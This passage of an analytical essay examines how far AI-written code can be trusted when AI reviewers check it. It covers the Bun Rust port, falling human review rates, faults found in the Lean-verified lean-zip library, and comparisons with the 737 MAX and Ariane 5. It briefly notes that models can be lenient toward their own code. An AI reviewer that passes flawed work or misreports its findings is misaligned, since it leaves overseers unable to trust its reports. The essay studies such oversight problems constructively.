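Rust did not remove all memory errors either. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot guarantee that the program uses memory correctly. A third-party log of Bun's code changes, *GC fixes, resolver hardening, and CI guardrails* (2026), lists fixes for this kind of error in several components three weeks after the merge. The log does not show whether the port introduced these errors, so this is only a hint.

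Outsiders can check a good deal of Sumner's account, because Bun's code and tests are public. Prisma, a database company that runs customers' programs on Bun, reports a test that ran the same script on both versions. The old version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the new one peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. The programmer Simon Willison found 563 Rust filenames in the Claude Code program file, and Willison (2026) gives the search command so that others can repeat it. The search confirms that Anthropic ships the port to its own customers, but not that the port is correct.

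The best outside check came later, when Bun added 1,517 tests from the test suite of Node.js, the established program that Bun aims to replace. These tests were in place by the August release (Bun, 2026). Because Bun's team did not write them, they could expose a misunderstanding that Bun's own tests shared with its code. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily repeat the port itself, because it used a model the company had not yet released.

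### Catch rates and false alarms

Anthropic sells Claude Code, including the workflow feature that ran the Bun reviews, so Sumner's account is also evidence about a product. He describes three of the "many" errors that the reviewers caught and gives no count of false alarms. The 19 regressions got past both the reviewers and the tests, but nobody can calculate the reviewers' catch rate without knowing how many faults they caught.

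A customer who wants to rely on an AI reviewer needs two numbers. The catch rate c is the share of real bugs that the reviewer reports, and the false-alarm share f is the proportion of its reports that are wrong. If the code contains B bugs and each correct report concerns a different one, the number of reports somebody has to deal with is

N = c × B / (1 − f)

In GitHub's own test, a pair of models caught 66.2% of critical bugs, which gives a value for c. If there were 100 such bugs and half of the reports were false alarms, an engineer would read about 132 reports to find 66 bugs. If 90% were false alarms, the engineer would read 662 reports to find the same 66 bugs and would probably begin to skip some. These false-alarm shares are invented, but they show why a customer learns little from a catch rate alone.

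False alarms also matter when no person reads the reports. If a report can block a merge automatically, every false alarm delays a release, which gives the customer a reason to make the reviewer less strict. The customer controls that setting, so a reviewer that did well in the vendor's test may not do as well once the customer has changed it.

### More code than people can review

Bun had one supervising engineer and a very good test suite. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a more ordinary case, a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged changes per engineer within a year. The researchers, who were from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford apart from one independent, analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April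 2026. Developers mainly used Cursor and later Claude Code, and by the end of that period about 90% of changes carried the company's label for AI-written work.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

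The 2.09-fold increase in the first row is for the 564 developers with at least three active months. AI may not have caused all of it, because developers chose when to start using the tools and everyone's output was rising. He and colleagues also compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, which gave their preferred estimate of 1.46-fold. They consider even that closer to an upper bound than an average, because the company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects.

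The company's total volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times. If the "before" percentages also hold for early 2025, 11 of every 100 changes at that time had no human review. Later there were 310 changes for every earlier 100, and 32% of them, about 99, had no human review. The number of changes without human review therefore rose about ninefold, although their share only tripled.

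In total, people wrote comments on more changes, with the number rising from 39 to about 65 on the same scale (0.21 × 310). But the typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company used AI to review the rest, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically.

Quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly, and the share that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. They also found that within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

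The merge rate is weak evidence because the review process that decides what to merge had itself become more automatic. The revert rate is better evidence, since a company that merges many bad changes should have to undo more of them. But somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it, and fewer people were reading the code. For example, if a team merged the refund function that overpays customers who cancel in February, and did so in March, nobody would see the error for eleven months, and it would not show up in the figures for reverts and quick fixes.

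He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. That narrow conclusion is appropriate because their measures miss incidents, hidden faults, and code that becomes harder to maintain. The study is more independent than most company reports, because the company only supplied data and none of its employees was an author. Other researchers can inspect the published analysis code but cannot rerun it, because the data are private.

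### Human review in AI developers' public projects

Outsiders can repeat a study of public code much more easily. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured human review in 2,135 public GitHub projects, of which 1,278 belonged to 179 prominent AI developers. A change counted as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it. For changes with no trace of AI, the review rate stayed at about 80% from early 2024 on. For changes with such traces, the median gap was 8.1 percentage points.

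The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Review rates were lowest among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once. They already had less review than others in early 2024, before these tools were in use, when about 50% of their changes had a human review. That share later fell below 30%.

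An earlier study of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026), found that most changes people co-wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members, although core members know the code best.

Both studies count only formal reviews, so they include an approval that took two seconds but miss a colleague who reads a change without leaving a review. The first study could trace AI in only 17% of changes by the end and treats this as a minimum, so some of the "non-AI" changes probably had AI help. These limits make the exact gap uncertain, but they affect the drop among fleet operators less, because that compares the same kind of contributor over time.

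### A fault outside the proof

AI has made formal proofs much less work to write. Lean is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Kim Morrison, one of its core developers, used Claude Code to build lean-zip, a library that compresses and decompresses files. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), this took about two months and roughly 660 Claude Code sessions. In June 2026, Lean (2026) said of the project that an AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, passed its tests and "proved the code correct".

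One of the main theorems is about a round trip. Let C(x, ℓ) be the result of compressing data x at level ℓ, and let D be decompression. In the April 2026 version, for every x shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (1 GiB) and every ℓ,

D(C(x, ℓ)) = x

This means that compressing any input under that size and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. No test suite could establish this, because there are too many possible inputs. It also follows that two different inputs can never compress to the same output at the same level, since D would have to return both.

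The theorem covers D only on data that C produced, so it does not determine what D does with a damaged file or one that an attacker made. It does not require compression either. If C and D both returned their input unchanged, then D(C(x, ℓ)) = D(x) = x and the theorem would hold. Lean-zip does much more than return its input, since it has other proofs about the standard compression method and its components, and it passed zlib's tests. But a reader who sees only the words "proved correct" cannot tell which of these properties the proofs cover.

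*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer tested lean-zip in April 2026 by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then had the agent test it with standard bug-finding tools. The agent found two faults in 105,823,818 runs.

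The first was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A ZIP file's header lists the size of the compressed data that follows. Lean-zip tried to read that amount without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of data made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the listed size first.

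The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. It does this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. For the largest possible n,

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which becomes 23

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read a practically unlimited amount into them. A file that overwrites memory this way can sometimes allow an attacker to take control of a program. When the post appeared, the fault affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

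As on Ariane 5, a number was too large for the space engineers had given it. The same 156-byte file could trigger the overflow if its header contained a different number. If lean-zip had compared the header with the real file size, it would have rejected both versions of the file, though the runtime would still have had its fault. Proving more about compression would not have helped with either problem.

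An independent proof checker would not have caught the overflow either. Several people have written their own versions of Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, so one version can catch a mistake in another. But the overflow was in the runtime, which executes the finished program and plays no part in checking proofs. Every kernel could correctly accept the proofs without detecting it.

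The proofs seemed to help where they applied. The agent found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code itself, although Lean's type system is probably part of the reason, and a weekend of fuzzing can miss rare faults. The post includes a five-line program that triggers the overflow, so anyone can reproduce the main finding.

One Claude model wrote lean-zip and another found the faults in it, but the second model ran the code instead of only reviewing it. Someone other than the code's author also chose what to test, including the archive code that nobody had tried to prove correct.

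## Analysis: how far the comparison with AI holds

Unlike in the test of lean-zip, the people who chose what to examine on the 737 MAX and Ariane 5 either relied on the developer's description of the product or shared the developer's assumptions about it. An AI company that checks its own code could have either problem. But its checkers are AI systems rather than people, software is cheaper to test than aircraft, and two famous failures may be a poor guide to what usually happens.

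### Who does what in each case

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Ariane 5 flight 501 | Developer-run AI verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirement | The FAA writes the regulations, and Boeing wrote the requirements for MCAS | The project partners, who agreed to leave out the trajectory | An AI model, often working from a short ticket |
| Who selects what to examine | The FAA, relying on Boeing's description of MCAS | The project partners, who also kept the real SRIs out of the system tests | The company, through its settings and its instructions to the reviewer |
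| Who hears of doubts | Boeing colleagues | The Inquiry Board reported no doubts | The company, if it keeps the reviewer's reports |
| What triggers a new review | A change to the design, although the 2016 redesign of MCAS did not lead to a full reassessment | Nothing led to a new analysis of BH when the rocket changed | Normally a change to the code |
| Which old component people trust | The angle-of-attack vanes, and much of a design from 1967 | The SRI software from Ariane 4 | Existing code, and an AI model with a good record |

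A developer can influence a requirement even when a regulator writes it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) found that the MAX had to meet a mixture of rules dating from 1967 to the time of Boeing's application. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure adds that the FAA let Boeing leave out a crew alerting system that has been common on newly certified airliners since 1982, because Boeing argued that fitting one would be impractical and expensive. With the refund function, the model reads the ticket and decides how long a month is, and nobody outside the company has even as much say as the FAA had.

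Companies normally review software when someone proposes changing the code. That would not have helped on Ariane 5, where the rocket had changed but the alignment software had not. The MAX's vanes escaped review for a similar reason. MCAS did change, but Boeing did not keep its safety assessments up to date. JATR members suggested "feedback paths", so that when a design changes, people revisit the safety assessments that depended on the old version.

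People and AI reviewers differ most in how their doubts can reach others and be remembered. Boeing's authorized representatives could have contacted the FAA, even if they did not. Whistleblowers gave the House committee records, including Boeing's 2016 survey. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the Renton factory, emailed the 737's general manager in June 2018 about safety problems in production. He got a meeting five weeks later and eventually testified to Congress. An AI reviewer sends its report wherever the company's software directs it, and if the company deletes the report, nobody may remember the objection. But a company that keeps every report has a far more complete record than Boeing's emails and minutes provide.

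### A simple model of escaped faults

Simple arithmetic shows why it matters whether the author and checker share a blind spot. Let p be the probability that a proposed change is faulty. Let m be the probability that the checker misses an ordinary fault, one it can recognise but may overlook. Let c be the share of faults that fall in a shared blind spot, which the checker always misses.

A faulty change has probability c of falling in the blind spot, and then the fault certainly escapes. It has probability 1 − c of being ordinary, and then it escapes with probability m. The chance that a change is faulty and the fault escapes is therefore

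p[c + (1 − c)m]

Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and the checker misses 10% of ordinary faults. These values, and the 30% for c, are illustrative rather than measured.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that a fault escapes | Escaped faults per 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker, no blind spot | 0.05 × 0.10 | 0.5% | 50 |
| One checker, c = 30% | 0.05 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) | 1.85% | 185 |
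| Two checkers with the same blind spot | 0.05 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10²) | about 1.5% | about 154 |
| The same first checker, and a second that misses any fault independently with probability 10% | 0.05 × 0.37 × 0.10 | about 0.19% | about 19 |

The second checker with the same blind spot still catches ordinary faults, but few of those are left. However many such checkers the company adds, the figure cannot fall below p × c, or 1.5%. Improving the first checker also helps little. Halving m to 5% lowers the figure from 1.85% to about 1.7%, while halving c to 15% lowers it to about 1.2%.

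The last row is optimistic, because any real checker has a blind spot of its own. If the second checker could also never catch 30% of faults, but its blind spot was independent of the first checker's, the chance of an escape would be 0.05 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 0.68%. With a second model from another company, the chance is probably between 0.68% and 1.5%, since experiments have found that different companies' models share some errors, but fewer than two copies of one model do.

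Engineers have used this kind of reasoning on backup equipment for decades. They split a component's failure rate into independent failures and common-cause failures, which disable the whole group at once. The common-cause share is called the beta factor. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Beta differs from c because it is a share of failures, which for a checker are the faults it misses. In the example, the checker misses 37% of faults and the blind spot accounts for 30 of those 37 points, so beta would be about 81%.

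*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) applies the same split to software in the control systems of nuclear power plants. It treats a common-cause failure as the product of a cause and a coupling factor that lets the cause affect several components. For the refund function, the cause is the idea that every month has 30 days. The author and reviewer share at least two coupling factors, their weights and the ticket they both start from. Using another company's model removes the shared weights but leaves the shared ticket. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly notes that separate reviewers may still share the author's training biases or read the same misleading documentation.

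### Is there really a blind spot?

The model assumes a sharp line between faults that a checker sometimes misses and faults that it always misses. In reality, some faults are just harder to catch than others, but a small test in Zietsman's *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found a surprisingly sharp line. Four AI tools, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each reviewed five short functions five times. Each function contained one planted bug that broke a published industry convention, and the tools had no specification to check the code against.

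In 19 of the 20 combinations of tool and function, the tool found the bug either in all five runs or in none, so running the same tool again would have changed almost nothing. One function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught this every time, while Claude and OpenAI's Codex always missed it, and Claude confidently stated the swapped figures as the correct international rule. No tool caught the bug in a function that checked the order of medical diagnosis codes.

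Claude and Codex missed the same two of the five bugs in every run. Codex as a second checker would have caught nothing more, while Gemini would have caught one of the two. These results don't show that c is 40% in ordinary code, because Zietsman planted bugs designed to test this idea instead of letting the models make their own mistakes. Zietsman also calls the results directional. On textbook bugs, such as an error in the leap-year rule, Claude found all five in every run.

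*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports less extreme results from a larger experiment, which reused the items and planted errors from the earlier study of fresh sessions. Two fresh reviews by Claude, which had written the items, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude did on its own work.

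Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the planted errors, so an m of 10% may be optimistic. But some of the errors were not in code, and the scoring matched locations and keywords, so it may have missed some correct findings.

A blind spot can also shrink. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) notes that work after Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment used better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures to drastically cut the number of failures that separately written programs shared. Ron and colleagues cite research that traced many shared faults to ambiguities and omissions in the specification. A company could therefore reduce c by writing a clearer ticket, without changing either model.

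### AI checkers have no career to protect

The first of four objections to the comparison is that Boeing's problem came from human motives. The people checking for the FAA had salaries, managers and colleagues, and some of them feared the consequences of reporting pressure. According to the House committee, Boeing also gave the MAX's chief project engineer restricted stock options after the first flight in 2016 as thanks for keeping to the schedule. An AI reviewer has no pay or promotion to lose by blocking a release.

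This is a real advantage, but a company can change the result of a check without frightening the checker, because it controls the reviewer's settings. Suppose the reviewer is delaying too many releases, so the company lets more of its objections pass, and the share of ordinary faults that get through rises from 10% to 30%. With c still at 30%, the chance that a fault escapes becomes

0.05 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 2.55%

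up from 1.85%. The reviewer is exactly as honest as before.

The company also trains the model. If it rewarded a reviewer during training for approving changes quickly, it could unintentionally make the reviewer lenient. This is a guess about incentives, and researchers have not shown it in experiments on AI reviewers. They have shown that a model can be lenient toward its own code even though it has no career.

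The objection is right that an AI reviewer is easier to examine than a person. Outsiders can read its instructions and the rule for blocking a merge, and test the same version of the model on faults they already know about. By contrast, nobody can rerun the 2013 meeting at which a representative agreed to play down MCAS. But these checks help only if the company lets outsiders see the settings it actually uses.

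### A valid proof is valid whoever wrote it

Supporters of formal verification can fairly object that the MAX comparison does not fit proofs, because if a reliable proof checker accepts a proof, it does not matter whether an engineer, a rival or the developer's own model wrote it. In the formula, a proof that covers the whole specification sets m to zero.

How much the proof helps depends on whether the blind spot affects the specification. If all the blind-spot faults are in the specification, the proof lowers the chance of an escape only from 1.85% to 1.5%. If someone without the blind spot wrote the specification, the proof can catch those faults as well. For example, many of the missile-defence programs used the wrong circle. A specification that correctly required the smallest circle containing the three points would have exposed the error, because no valid proof could show that those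 programs met it.

Zietsman makes the related argument that an AI reviewer with no outside specification can only compare the code with itself. Another company's model makes different mistakes, but it has no more information about what the customer wanted. In one of Zietsman's tests, comments in the code had accidentally stated the industry convention that each bug broke, so Claude only had to compare the code with its comments. After Zietsman replaced them with neutral comments, Claude failed in all five runs to notice that a function for estimating interest rates used the wrong method. Each time, it raised a concern about the order of the data instead and declared the code correct.

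An outside author can get the specification wrong too. Jézéquel and Meyer's example contract for the Ariane conversion left out the lower limit. A sensible requirement can also be impossible to prove as written. Boeing's own requirements for MCAS included that it should "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and should "not interfere with dive recovery". The House committee found that the finished system violated both. As quoted, neither requirement mentions a failed sensor, and a proof tool could not check the first until someone defined "objectionable". So the objection holds for the proof, but the people relying on it still have to ask who wrote the specification and what that person knew.

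### The expertise sits with the developer

The Special Committee defended delegation in large part by arguing that the people who understand a complicated product mostly work for the company that makes it. JATR, which was much more critical of the MAX certification, also described delegation as a useful source of expertise and common practice at most of the world's aviation authorities. The argument may be stronger for AI, because a developer's model can read an entire codebase that no outside engineer has time to learn.

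However, developers are experts on their product, and both accidents depended on facts about its use: how quickly airline pilots would respond on the MAX, and the flight path on Ariane 5. In Zietsman's test, the rule about diagnosis codes was in published guidelines, and an experienced medical coder would probably have known it. Spotting the February error in the refund function takes no software expertise, since anyone in the billing department knows how many days February has.

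This suggests dividing the work differently. The developer can reasonably do most of the verification, because it takes detailed knowledge of the code. An outsider can help more with validation, by stating how people will use the software and questioning the assumptions behind it. Validation takes less time than repeating all the tests, but the outsider still has to understand the product well enough to ask good questions, and the FAA did not understand MCAS that well.

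The scarcity argument is also weaker for software than for aircraft. The FAA would need thousands more engineers to replace its designees. In software, the scarce people are those who know what a program is for, but a customer can pay for another company's model to review the code, or for a fuzzing run like the one on lean-zip, without hiring a new department.

### The cases were chosen because they failed

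The MAX and Ariane 5 are in textbooks because they went wrong. If most delegated checks work, a comparison that starts from two disasters will make delegation look worse than it is. The safety record supports this objection. When JATR reviewed the MAX, it noted that the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and that US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. Regulators delegated checks throughout that time. Reused software also usually works.

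So the accidents cannot show how often such checks fail, but the inquiries had the records to trace in detail how a check that looks thorough can miss something. Work that nobody chose for its failures gives better evidence of how common a weakness is. The Gujarat trial and the experiments on AI reviewers both found that the way a check is arranged changes its results, which the accident inquiries also suggested.

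A good record can mislead as well. In the example, a checker with no blind spot lets a fault through in 0.5% of changes, and one with a 30% blind spot in 1.85%. The chance of seeing no escaped faults at all in 100 changes is

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61% without the blind spot, and 0.9815¹⁰⁰ ≈ 15% with it

A customer with a perfect record over 100 changes would have some reason to prefer the first explanation, but could not rule out the second. That reasoning also assumes that someone notices every escaped fault straight away. Customers who are owed or overpaid $2 rarely start an inquiry, whereas two crashes led to several official ones. Ordinary software failures are much less likely to become famous, so the selection of cases can distort the comparison in both directions.

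### Conditions with some evidence from AI

Work on AI-written code gives at least some support to five conditions under which a regulator or customer could rely on a check by a developer's AI, though a few of the tests are very small.

1. **Someone other than the author model states the conditions of use and supplies some of the expected answers.** Ariane 5 is the main case. In Zietsman's experiments, tests written from the industry rules caught every planted bug, including those that every AI tool missed. The comparison was unfair, because whoever wrote the tests knew where the bugs were. But it does show that a test can contain a fact that the models lack.

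2. **The reviewer starts in a fresh context, and a strong model from another company also reviews code whose failure would be serious.** The fresh context has the better evidence, from the experiments on models' leniency toward their own work. Song found that adding another model helped, without settling whether this was because it was different or because it was better.

3. **Some of the evidence comes from running the finished code in realistic conditions.** Running lean-zip exposed faults outside its proofs, and Bun's existing test suite caught mistakes in the port. Lions recommended complete tests with as much real equipment and realistic data as possible before any mission. His Board also wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best accepted methods show that it is correct, where the Ariane programme had assumed the reverse.

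4. **The developer reports the catch rate and false-alarm share for the exact model and settings it uses, and measures them again when it changes either.** In Zietsman's test, Amazon's coding tool ran on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Amazon had adapted. It never found a bug in a function that checks ships' identification numbers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it every time. One model's record says little about a close relative, much as Ariane 4's record said little about Ariane 5. The difference might come from Amazon's changes or from the newer version.

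5. **The developer keeps the raw record of every review and never counts a failed review as an approval.** Song checked the records of 900 review sessions and found that 14 had crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output. The original scoring had treated them as reviews that found nothing. In software that merges a change when the reviewer has no objection, the same mistake would approve code that nobody had reviewed. All 14 were among the 540 sessions that used other companies' models, a rate of 2.6%. At that rate, even a checker with no blind spot would let through faults in about 0.62% of changes instead of 0.5%. For the other 360 sessions Song had no raw output at all, and so could not confirm what the model had written.

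### Conditions that rest on analogy alone

The remaining four come from the accidents, human inspectors or general argument. They may well be right, but none of the studies discussed so far tested them on AI checks.

1. **A change in where or how the code runs triggers a new review, even if the code stays the same.** Both accidents support this. A customer who moves the refund function to a product with annual billing would need to have it checked again. The developer's software would see no change to the function.

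2. **The reviewer's objections reach the outsider without the developer choosing which ones to pass on.** This comes from the MAX. Besides open lines to the FAA for Boeing's representatives, some JATR members wanted manufacturers to have a safety team independent of the designers, with the authority to influence the design. For AI, the reviewing software could send a copy of every serious objection to the regulator or customer. If this produced thousands of false alarms a week, nobody would read them, so the arrangement might need a limit to the most serious findings.

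3. **The outsider picks a random sample of accepted changes and pays someone else to check them again.** The support is experimental, from Gujarat, but the inspectors were people and the trial changed several things at once. An AI reviewer will not become more careful because it expects a second check. The company that sets its instructions might, which is probably how this would work if it works at all.

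4. **The developer records which model wrote each part of the check.** *Bounded Loops* (2026) argues that a model with a blind spot may write code that omits a case and then write a test that does not look for it, so that the tests pass and the code is still wrong. It suggests flagging such shared authorship in the way people flag a conflict of interest. It also proposes a way to find out whether this matters: plant faults written by one model, run them against tests written by the same model and then by a different one, and compare how many escape. That experiment would come close to measuring c. Existing measurements mostly compare two programs that solve the same problem, while here one model writes the program and the other writes its test.

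Meeting all nine conditions for every change would waste money. They make sense for software whose failure could kill people or lose a mission, and perhaps for code such as the refund function if millions of customers rely on it. A customer can meet some of them without the developer's help, for example by stating how it will use the software and testing the finished product in that use. But outsiders can't see the reviewer's settings, its failed runs or the objections the developer overrode unless the developer cooperates. A large customer could require that cooperation in a contract, while smaller ones would probably need a regulator to require it.
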